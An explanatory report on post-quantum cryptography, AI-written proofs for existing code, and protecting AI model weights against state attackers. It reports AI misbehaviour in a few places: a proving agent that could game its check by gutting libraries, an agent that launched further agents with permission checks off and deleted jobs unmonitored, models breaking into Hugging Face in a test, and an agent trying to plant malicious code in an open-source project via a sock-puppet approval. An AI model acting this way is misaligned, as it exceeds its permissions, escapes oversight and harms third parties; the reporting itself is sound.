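In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) writes that the NSA's advice surprised him because the post-quantum schemes are all relatively new. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based on lattices, like HAWK, but the attack on HAWK does not affect them.

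Anthropic has also looked for attacks on these two standards. On November 30 it published a quantum method for solving some of the lattice problems behind them, which unreleased Claude models had found. The method beats earlier ones only on problems far larger than anyone uses. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by an independent group of cryptographers, estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards. The best previously known attacks need far fewer operations and are still far from practical.

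The result means that enlarging each component of such a scheme adds much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead gain strength by adding components of a fixed size. CIRG expects improved versions of the attack and does not know whether they will make the standards easier to break. Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in lattices with this kind of regular structure and more in lattices without it. NIST (2026) remains confident in both standards.

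ML-KEM and ML-DSA have so far survived a search for attacks by the company whose model weakened HAWK, which is better evidence of security than a clean record under human review alone. Valsorda finds it reassuring that the labs' best result was purely theoretical. But the public may not know what else the labs have found. int08h quotes a report in *The Information* that OpenAI's chief research officer told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. CIRG has asked the labs to publish what they tried, which schemes resisted and how much effort each search took.

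### Replacing a broken scheme

A flaw in one cryptographic program is usually quick to fix. When a verified library such as libcrux computes wrong results, its developers correct the code, and users install the update and keep the same scheme. If the scheme itself is broken, every program that follows it correctly is vulnerable. Both ends of a connection must support a replacement before either can use it, and organisations must issue new keys and certificates. Some devices check their updates with code or keys that nobody can change after manufacture, and the NSA warns that buying equipment without post-quantum protection now could mean costly hardware replacement later.

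Replacing an encryption scheme also comes too late for some data. The NSA believes that adversaries are storing encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later, and no update can protect a message they have already copied. Signatures are different because a forger needs to break the scheme while people still trust it.

Replacing widely used cryptography is slow. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that NIST's October plan would disallow RSA and elliptic curves only after 2035. That is eleven years after it finalised the replacements. NIST has since promised a faster schedule, though Soghoian warns that a rushed migration could take important systems down. The stock-and-flow model's assumption of instant repair was nearly true of HAWK but would be badly wrong for a scheme in wide use.

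### Combining an old scheme with a new one

Engineers can reduce the risk of choosing a weak scheme by using two at once, which is called a hybrid. To set up an encryption key, both sides run an old scheme and a new one and mix the two resulting secrets. An attacker has to break both, which takes about as many steps as breaking each one separately and adding the totals, so a well-built hybrid is at least as strong as the stronger scheme. For signatures, the signer attaches one from each scheme and the recipient checks that both are valid. If the recipient accepted either one alone, the hybrid would be only as strong as the weaker scheme.

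SIKE shows the benefit of combining a new scheme with an established one. Google and Cloudflare paired it with an elliptic-curve scheme when they tried it on real web connections in 2019, so the 2022 break did not by itself expose the traffic from that experiment.

Hybrids need more data and code, and the extra code may contain flaws. They also protect less than they seem to if one event can weaken both schemes, or if one scheme is already weak. A quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve scheme in a common hybrid, leaving only the new scheme to provide protection. A practical attack on P-256 would do the same if the hybrid uses that curve. CIRG therefore recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and building systems that can replace either one quickly. It also wants NIST to standardise a wider range of designs, including less efficient ones, so that engineers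 have something to switch to.

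## AI-written proofs for code that already exists

A mathematical proof can establish whether a particular program ever writes outside its memory, although nobody can prove that the lattice problems behind ML-KEM are hard to solve. Until recently, proofs about programs took so much work that people wrote them only for small systems such as seL4, whose developers needed about 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools, for 8,700 lines of C. If AI can write such proofs for old code, the owners of a legacy system can get one of the main benefits of a rebuild without replacing their code.

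On October 22, 2026, Anthropic and the verification start-up Theorem published a study in which Anthropic's Claude model proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Within three weeks, the security firm Zellic and Google DeepMind published proofs about other existing software.

### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

To prove an old program correct, someone first has to write down what it should do, and the people who knew may have left years ago. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this problem by reusing test harnesses, which many open-source projects have already written for OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service. A harness is a short program that passes a string of bytes to the library being tested. The fuzzer looks for inputs that crash the harness, and Anthropic and Theorem set out to prove that there are none.

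Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the steps. A compiler first turns the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V processors. It adds checks that stop the program if it touches memory it shouldn't or does something the C language leaves undefined, so a silent error becomes a crash. A tool then combines this program with Theorem's mathematical descriptions of a RISC-V processor and a Linux process, and generates the statement to prove. Nobody writes any part of the statement by hand. For a program P, it amounts to this:

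for every input x smaller than 64 MB and every environment e, P(x, e) ends normally

The environment e covers how the operating system answers the program's requests and where in memory it puts the program.

A Claude agent then writes a proof in Rocq, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Rocq's checker accepts or rejects the proof, so nobody has to read it or trust the model. If the agent finds a bug, it patches the library and has to prove the statement for the patched program. The agent could cheat by patching the library until it does nothing, because a program that does nothing never crashes. The researchers discouraged this by penalising patches and giving extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. They also logged and audited every patch.

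The proofs are about compiled code because that leaves less to take on trust. A proof about C source code needs an exact account of the C language and doesn't cover compiler errors, so seL4's developers had to build extra tools to check GCC's output. Compiled code also includes the supporting routines that a program relies on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes fuzzing a version of the compression library zlib that came with a correctness proof in Lean, another proof language. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. A proof about the whole compiled program would have had to account for the runtime too.

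### What Claude proved and what it found

Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses. The Russian news site OpenNET reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). A typical program had 18,000 machine instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction.

That much text is expensive because AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. At an assumed 10 to 20 tokens per line, the finished proofs alone come to about two to four billion tokens. The agents' reasoning and failed attempts add more. Lim and colleagues say the token cost has to fall before verification can become as routine as fuzzing. Reusing proofs could reduce it, since many libraries depend on the same smaller libraries.

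As with seL4, attempting a proof was a good way to find bugs, and the agents found hundreds. A fuzzer would be unlikely to reach some of these bugs, because only inputs of tens of megabytes trigger them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files (CVE-2026-56132).

For now, these bug fixes probably protect people more than the proofs do, because hardly anyone runs the programs that Claude verified. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people use these libraries on x86 or Arm processors, with a different C library. And where Claude patched a bug, the proof covers only the patched version, which users don't have until the maintainers accept the fix. Maintainers are slow to do so, and Anthropic knew of patches for only 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had disclosed by November 2.

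cJSON, a popular C library for reading JSON data, is an extreme case. Joshua Rogers describes memory flaws that affect every version up to 1.7.19 and were still in the current code. Development had been more or less stagnant for four years, and in a few cases a patch was waiting, unmerged, in the same thread as the report. A proof about a repaired copy of such a library does nothing for the people who install the original.

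### What a harness leaves out

The guarantee covers only single-threaded programs, so it excludes errors that depend on timing between threads. It also assumes that Theorem's descriptions of Linux and the processor are accurate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) stresses that the proofs apply only to the specified inputs and this modelled environment. The 64 MB limit matters less, because the researchers can raise it by generating a new statement and repeating the proof.

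A more serious limit is that each proof covers only the calls its harness makes. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with an invented library that lets a program open a data stream, read from it any number of times, and close it. The read function should never copy more data than remains, but it mistakenly checks each request against the stream's total size. The first read is safe because the whole stream remains. But if a program requests 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, only 24 bytes remain for the second read, and the function copies 16 bytes from beyond the end. The harness reads only once, so an agent can prove that the harness never crashes even though ordinary programs can still trigger the memory error.

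Lim and colleagues therefore want agents to prove what they call verification harnesses. The input to a harness determines which of the library's functions it calls, in what order and with what values, and the harness skips any call that breaks the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream. A proof would then cover every program that uses the library properly. They built these harnesses for 29 libraries with agents' help, checked them by hand and published them as challenges. Proving them is harder, because the agent has to reason about sequences of calls of any length and about the state the library keeps between them.

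The 239 proofs still have value despite this criticism. Many libraries do one main job, such as decoding a file, and a harness that feeds hostile bytes to the decoder tests what an attacker would most likely try. Some harnesses check for more than crashes. For example, one may compress data, decompress it and stop if the result differs from the original, so a proof that it never stops early also establishes that decompression restores the original data.

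The researchers also proved stronger properties for a few programs. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for its data format. It also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language, with a proof that the interpreter follows the behaviour of CPython, the standard version. The researchers still compared the two on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results matched in 99.95% of cases and differed on roughly 850 programs. OpenNET describes these as known edge cases, but they show why people keep testing after a proof, because the proof relies on a written description of Python that may not match CPython everywhere.

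### Signal, x86 and a teaching kernel

Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify part of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app, aiming to prove much more than the absence of crashes (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). A person guides one agent in writing the specification in Lean. Other agents then search for proofs on their own, and Lean's checker accepts only proofs of the approved specification.

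The properties they proved include forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes private again some time after such a theft. They also proved that the initial exchange of keys stays secret and that users can tell who they are talking to. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and apply to the compiled, unmodified library code. The company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives only "over three million lines", so the two counts may cover different parts of the work.

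The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, made up of specifications and a description of the Arm processor. That is one line for every 250 lines of proof, but more than twice the length of the seL4 kernel. Proofs of this type also assume that the encryption schemes are strong. If the schemes that Signal's key exchange combines turned out to be weak, the theorems would still be true but the messages might not be private.

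EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the verification covers a harness for one-to-one conversations, not the whole libsignal library. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and timing and other side channels among the parts without a proof. The agents found no new flaws in the code they covered, in contrast to the hundreds of bugs in the OSS-Fuzz libraries. But libsignal is a single library, written largely in Rust by encryption specialists.

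Zellic, the firm that audited Ubuntu's Rust tools, worked on a problem closer to everyday computing. Most servers have x86 processors, which are much harder to describe mathematically than RISC-V, and most Linux programs use the C library glibc, which is more complicated than musl, the library used in the Anthropic study. On the processor Zellic chose, glibc compares two strings with a routine of 316 instructions and 45 jumps, compared with 14 instructions and 4 jumps for musl on RISC-V. glibc also runs about ten times as many different instructions before a program's own code starts.

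*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what Zellic and its partner V12 believe is the first published proof about a complete run of such a program. The theorem establishes that every run that gets past start-up ends in a specified way. It allows the program to crash or get stuck during start-up, but restricts what the program can do there, including what it may print. The proof assumes that the processor is the same as the one in Zellic's test machine, that Linux never refuses a request for memory and that nothing outside interferes with the program. The project had started only about six weeks earlier. The proof demonstrates the method and doesn't yet protect any widely used library.

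*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how researchers used AI agents to verify all of xv6, a small, simple Unix-like kernel that universities use for teaching, down to the bytes of the compiled kernel. xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines. That is 240 lines of proof per line of code, compared with about 23 for seL4's original proof. The ratio is presumably higher because machine code involves more detail and because the agents didn't need to keep the proof short.

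The researchers found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it. They also found one in the mathematical description of RISC-V that their proof relied on. A similar mistake surprised seL4's developers in 2026, when a sound proof turned out to rely on an inaccurate description of the processor.

| Code | What the agents proved | Main assumptions and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 239 harnesses for 123 libraries | No crash on any input under 64 MB | One thread, a modelled processor and Linux, only the calls in the harness |
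| Signal's one-to-one messaging | Secrecy of messages and identity of users | Strong encryption schemes, no side channels, 26,000 trusted lines |
| An x86 program using glibc | Every run that gets past start-up ends as specified | One processor model, one thread, no refused memory requests |
| The xv6 kernel | A precise theorem about the kernel and a simple program running on it | Accurate models of the processor, memory and devices |

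### The dispute over what cheap proofs are worth

Ten months before the Anthropic study, Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. The argument is mainly economic. By Kleppmann's count, seL4 took half a person-day of proof work per line of code, and for most software that much work would cost more than the bugs. Users also bear much of the cost of bugs, so developers have even less reason to pay for a proof. AI makes proofs cheap, and writing them is an unusually safe job for a model that makes things up, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again.

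Events have moved faster than some careful forecasts. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* treated proof effort as growing with the square of a program's size and took 20 person-years for seL4's 10,000 lines as its starting point:

effort = 20 × (n / 10,000)² person-years for n lines of code

A program of 100,000 lines would then take 2,000 person-years to verify, or 200 if AI made the work ten times faster. According to the essay, a speed-up of 3 to 10 times was most plausible over the next few years, so big projects would stay out of reach. A project that covered 123 libraries in one go doesn't refute this, because most of Claude's proofs establish only that one sequence of calls doesn't crash, while seL4's proof covers everything the kernel does. xv6 is a fairer comparison. The formula gives about nine person-years for a kernel of its size, and agents wrote the proof.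 The xv6 proof is also evidence against the essay's doubt that AI would help much with programs whose parts run at the same time.

Kleppmann conceded that the difficulty would move to the specification, because somebody has to know whether the proved properties are the ones that matter. Practitioners in 2026 report the same. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an Anthropic engineer asked Claude to formalise one of the company's programs and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They call this good news but add that finding bugs doesn't establish whether the code is correct. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the model did most of the proving by itself, and people spent most of their effort checking statements and definitions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have some interest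 in stressing the part that still needs experts.

Keles (2026) objects in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a proof is harder to check than a bug report. Anyone can check a bug report by running the test case. A proof covers all possible inputs, and one mistake in the definitions, the model of the machine or the checker may invalidate it. Few people can read those parts well enough to notice. Before AI, a proof took experts years and other experts reviewed it, so readers could assume that "formally verified" meant something substantial. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of supposedly verified software a thousandfold, and reviewers can't keep up. An agent can now prove something trivial about a program, and the program's owner can advertise it as verified.

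Keles credits proofs about compiled code with removing the compiler and the programming language from the list of things to trust. The remaining list is still long. For example, the xv6 project found a mistake in a description of RISC-V that many other people also rely on. When the Ethereum Foundation reviewed the verification of SP1, a system for showing that a computation ran correctly, its list of trusted parts included the same project's official RISC-V description, the tools that translate code into Lean, and the theorem statements themselves.

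Keles wants every claim of verification to come with a list like that, and says Anthropic, Theorem and DeepMind already provide one. Kleppmann would answer the broader worry by arguing that writing a specification is far easier than writing a proof by hand. This is true of a compression format, but checking DeepMind's 26,000 trusted lines requires understanding both encryption and processor design. Reusing the trusted parts would partly help. If hundreds of proofs share one description of a processor, experts have to check it only once, and each new project is another chance to find its mistakes.

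Saxe objects that even a correct proof of a sensible property may not protect anyone. In one of Saxe's examples, a program trusts a website that has been hacked, so the proof's precondition doesn't hold when the program runs. Modern programs also depend on services run by other organisations, which don't share their code, so nobody can verify the whole system without simplifying it dangerously. An agent also can't prove that a program follows a rule until someone has written the rule down, which nobody had done in Saxe's hospital example.

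The usual reply is that trying to write a specification reveals such rules. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives an example from the Monad blockchain. Monad's developers began to formalise the rules for account balances before anyone had written the code, and within a few weeks they found a mistake in the design document. They first proved that an abstract model of the rules was correct, and later proved that the C++ function matched the model. So proofs can catch logic bugs too, but these developers had a document describing the intended rules. An agent looking at the hospital's old database would have only the code, and would have to ask somebody what the rules were meant to be.

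Verification doesn't address Saxe's last point, that an attacker who persuades an employee to hand over a password doesn't need a bug. Saxe still wants developers to fix as many bugs as possible, especially in widely used code, and treats proof as one of several security investments.

### Translating old C into Rust

Automatic translation is a third option, besides proving old code correct and designing a new system. It keeps the old program's architecture and, ideally, its behaviour, but adds Rust's protection against memory errors. DARPA's TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust), announced in 2024, aims to automatically produce the kind of Rust that a skilled programmer would write. This is hard because a literal translation copies C's unchecked use of memory addresses into unsafe blocks, where the compiler can guarantee little more than it could for the original C.

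A translation could also introduce logic bugs, as the rewrite of Ubuntu's tools did. A proof that the new program behaves like the old one on every valid input would rule out most such bugs. The new program would still have any logic bugs that were in the original, so developers would have to search for those separately. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* warns that checking a translation requires an exact mathematical description of both languages, and that cautious organisations may still refuse to replace a whole program.

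The company Runtime Verification rewrote a small piece of the Linux kernel from C into Rust, used a tool called Aeneas to convert the Rust into Lean, and worked on a proof there. The test case was CVE-2024-53104, a memory flaw in Linux's driver for USB cameras. The company has a machine-checked proof for the core of the problem, but the full theorem still depends on four smaller results it has not yet proved. Loops caused much of the difficulty. The main technique shows only that a loop gives the right result if it finishes, so the company needed a separate argument that it does finish.

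Even a perfect translation relies on Rust's standard library, in which an AI search had already found memory flaws. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a public contest that the foundation and AWS started in November 2024 to verify that library piece by piece. Every Rust program, including those translated from C, would benefit from the result.

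### Whether proof favours old code or new

The case for keeping old code is strongest for small libraries that process files. These libraries have clear jobs, developers have often already written harnesses for them, and a proof doesn't require anyone to change how they use the library. New verified programs often require such changes. miTLS, a verified program for encrypted web connections, took ten years to develop, but few people use it, partly because applications written for the popular OpenSSL library would need rewriting. If an agent can prove that a well-tested C decoder has no memory errors on any input, translating it into Rust adds little protection and may introduce logic bugs.

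However, the maintainers have to ship the program that the agent proved. Every new release is a different program, so the proof needs repeating or repairing. Agents can do that work, but somebody has to pay for the tokens, and users of a free library benefit whether or not they contribute. This free-rider problem also left many of these libraries short of maintainers.

Among larger systems, those that engineers deliberately keep small are easier to verify. By the essay's formula, verifying Firecracker, which has about 50,000 lines of code, would take a ninth of the effort of verifying KVM, which has about 150,000. For all of Linux, with some 40 million lines, the formula gives 320 million person-years. That figure is too crude to take literally, but even if AI cut the effort by a factor of a million, 320 person-years of work would remain. Anthropic and Theorem's method also doesn't yet handle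 code that runs many threads at once on many processor cores, as Linux does.

A new component can also avoid features that make proofs difficult. *Keel* (2026) describes a small checker for the Linux kernel, designed for verification from the start, that decides whether to accept the safety proofs that come with certain small programs. Its developers fuzzed it alongside an existing unverified checker on about 64 million altered inputs. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory, while some inputs made the older checker compute undefined results or triggered internal warnings that can halt the machine. The fuzzing took only eight worker-hours and was no substitute for a determined AI search. But Anthropic's models had found more than 100 errors in Linux's own eBPF verifier, which does a similar job, so a small proved replacement for part of that work would be useful even if the rest of the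 kernel stayed the same.

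## Model weights: what protection against states is asked for and where labs stand

An AI lab's servers run Linux, virtual machines and many open-source libraries, so a flaw in any of them is also a flaw in the lab's systems. The model weights, the numbers set during training, are among the most valuable files on those servers, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

### Why weights are worth stealing

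*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, examines how to prevent such thefts. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

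While only the lab has the weights, every request goes through its servers, where the lab can refuse dangerous requests and ban abusive customers. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without these controls. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that thieves could remove a model's safeguards and redistribute it, and that theft by a rival country could erase years of technological advantage.

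A lab can't recall model weights once someone has copied them, whereas developers can patch a kernel and HAWK's designers could withdraw their scheme. The lab may not notice the theft, because the thief leaves the original in place. Even if faster search closes flaws sooner, a single flaw that stays open long enough to copy one file can let a thief take the weights, and fixing it afterwards protects only later models.

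Frontier weights take up terabytes, which helps defenders because large files take longer to steal. Copying 2 terabytes of weights takes about four and a half hours over a connection that carries a gigabit per second, but about six months if the lab limits outgoing traffic to a megabit per second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they would be very effective and hardly disturb legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive.

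### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. Each security level is the protection a lab needs against one of those classes.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Ordinary good practice, such as a second login step |
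| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few copies, an interface that hinders copying, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state agencies, which can run over 100 a year | Isolated storage, limits on output enforced by hardware, four independent layers |
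| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network except for production use, formally verified hardware for key parts, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

At SL3, a lab must assume that an attacker may already have a zero-day or work for the lab. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, so a monitor written in Rust or a formally verified kernel would not be enough alone. SL4 also requires confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory so that even someone who controls the operating system can't read it. The experts overwhelmingly agreed on its value, although it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024.

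They agreed much less about what would stop a state. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also insisted that weights can't be secure unless a lab limits access to a few tens of people, which others considered unnecessary or impossible.

### How far away SL5 is

RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". Its list of SL5 measures leaves out any that would need novel research, but labs would still have to develop many of those listed, and some could take years. RAND did not estimate the total time, and it expected labs to need help from the national security community.

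In 2025, the report's lead author, Nevo, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States was still years away from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states, and that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable of those states. Nevo wanted the government to start with small secure facilities that only run models, then build full-scale data centres for tens of billions of dollars. Labs wouldn't have to adopt all of this immediately, but the tools would be ready if a model became important enough to need them.

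The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise expects that labs could make some improvements quickly, but that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. In May 2026, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out to turn SL5 into a usable standard. That would make SL5 easier to plan for, but it does little to shorten the time needed to build a data centre that meets it.

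Even protecting weights at SL5 would leave a lab's research methods exposed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to these methods. Better methods have halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so they are valuable to a rival. They are also harder to protect than weights because an employee can reveal one in a conversation. A state that could not copy a lab's weights might still learn enough to train a similar model, though it would have to pay for the training.

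### What the labs say they can stop

Anthropic has published the most about the limits of its own security. Its main set of protections, ASL-3, covers both misuse and security. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report, says that ASL-3 is meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of zero-days. According to Anthropic, no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers.

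Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state (Anthropic, 2026). The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's control. It still covered state programmes that attack many targets with known techniques, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

The August report lists ten security controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, and hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts. Most resemble measures that RAND lists for SL2 to SL4. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so outsiders can't judge how complete the controls are.

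For the industry as a whole, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, goes further. It recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. Anthropic says it can't commit to this alone, because less careful rivals would take the lead. It does commit to "moonshot" research on protection against the best-resourced attackers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that versions before February 2026 committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

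Even the recommended SL4 may be too low. A model that could automate AI research would presumably be a top-priority target for every capable state, and RAND designed SL5 for that case.

According to Nevo, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had promised less in early 2025. For models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, DeepMind planned only SL2, which doesn't cover attacks by criminal syndicates or insiders. OpenAI committed to no specific security measures for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Those commitments are more than a year and a half old, and a company's actual security can be better than its promises. Anthropic's August 2026 statement about frontier developers covers both companies, but Anthropic competes with them and can't inspect their systems.

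Outside assessments are few and mostly rely on what the labs publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic 10% for its quantitative security thresholds because the company only vaguely estimated the resources it would devote to containment. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier labs were between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, and stressed that no lab states this publicly. Someone from the evaluator METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring for three weeks in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an external review of the August report but didn't.

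Nevo argues that competition won't produce enough security, because a lab that spends heavily on security falls behind, and because other people bear much of the harm from a theft. In another report, RAND describes several ways to enforce standards. A government could impose them on developers of high-risk models or on any developer that sells to federal agencies. An industry consortium could certify companies, or companies could regulate themselves with more help from the government. Anthropic also favours having third parties judge whether every frontier developer's protections are adequate.

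### Confirmed incidents and allegations

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have become public since. But RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

This record is weak evidence that weights are safe. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about had never become public.

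Attackers have got into AI companies in other ways. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about the breach and says they did not reach weights or customer data.

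*OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test* (Underhill, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that in July 2026 its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal security test. No state was involved, but the incident shows that current models can break into a real AI company without a person directing each step.

The main allegation against foreign companies is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the three US agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without requiring access to its weights or a flaw in the lab's software. Anthropic says its defences against distillation are "not yet highly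 robust".

### Which routes need a software flaw

RAND sorts 38 routes to the weights into nine groups, and found real examples of the vast majority of the routes. It doesn't classify them by whether they require a software flaw, so the last column is approximate.

| Group | Routes | Examples | Needs a software flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Zero-days, known flaws the lab hasn't patched | Yes |
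| Undermining access control | 4 | Flaws in login systems, deliberate backdoors | About half |
| AI-specific routes | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, distillation | Some |
| Stolen credentials | 4 | Tricking employees, guessing passwords | Mostly not |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Wrong settings, forgotten copies of the weights | No |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, signals that leak from equipment | Sometimes |
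| Physical access | 7 | Planted devices, break-ins, military takeover | Mostly not |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised suppliers or software libraries | Mostly not |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, extortion, spies who apply for jobs | No |

About eight of the 38 attack vectors clearly depend on a software bug. A memory-safe language or a formal proof could block some of those, but neither protects against a bribed employee. RAND warns that extra spending on defenses against one group of attacks doesn't make up for gaps in another.

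A state can also use its legal powers to order a company to hand over the weights, which doesn't require a zero-day. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state steals the weights in secret, and it expects labs to have a significantly harder time protecting them if their own government's intelligence services use state power at home.

The number of routes and the expert judgments about them don't show what share of state operations uses each route. For each class of attacker, RAND's experts rated every route from 1 to 5 on how likely a single operation using it would be to succeed against an average technology company with only SL1 security. They largely agreed about hacking and much less about physical access, supply chains and spies, where there is less public research. Nevo says that software flaws drive "a major portion" of data intrusions, without giving a figure. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich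 and colleagues rated spying and careless employees as highly feasible routes to research know-how for every class of attacker. Any count based on public cases would leave out the attacks that nobody detected.

Real attacks also combine routes. The Anthropic contractors combined a supplier, a software flaw and a stolen key. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had patched the flaw more than two years earlier, and rebuilding LastPass's servers would not have removed it.

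AI agents are becoming another type of insider. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led it to start more agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company's monitoring covered none of these agents, and people noticed only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes it was an accident, but a hijacked agent could have had the same access.

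### What AI-assisted search changes

The most capable states had plenty of zero-days before AI could find them. RAND cites a US military budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020 and a suggestion by the FBI's director that China has more than 175,000 hackers. A state that has already paid to find a flaw in common software can reuse it at little extra cost. Making flaws easier to find may even hurt such a state, because others could discover its secret ones sooner.

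AI probably helps these states more with attacking software that only one lab uses. Leading labs can have codebases of up to billions of lines, according to Nevo, and much of that code is internal, so a flaw in it is useful only to someone attacking that lab. RAND says top-priority operations are rare because each needs a dedicated team to study the target. If models can do much of that work, a state could run more of these operations.

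AI helps weaker attackers more than strong ones. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) concludes from cases between December 2025 and August 2026 that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", since AI now supplies the labour and tools that once set state-backed groups apart. The attackers in these cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Mythos. The report covers only misuse that Anthropic detected, but the company has little commercial reason to exaggerate how useful its models are to criminals.

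This weakens the distinction that Anthropic's commitments depend on. ASL-3 is meant to stop criminal groups, but not states with new chains of zero-days. A criminal group with a good model may be able to build such a chain, and ASL-3 isn't designed to stop that technique.

A model can't give a criminal group a network-equipment factory or the power to issue court orders, so attacks that depend on these will remain mostly with states. Supply-chain attacks through open-source software require neither. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In ten runs, models took action against real targets. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive people as well as software. It tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project inside a genuine bug fix, using a second account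 it controlled to approve the change, but it had picked the wrong target.

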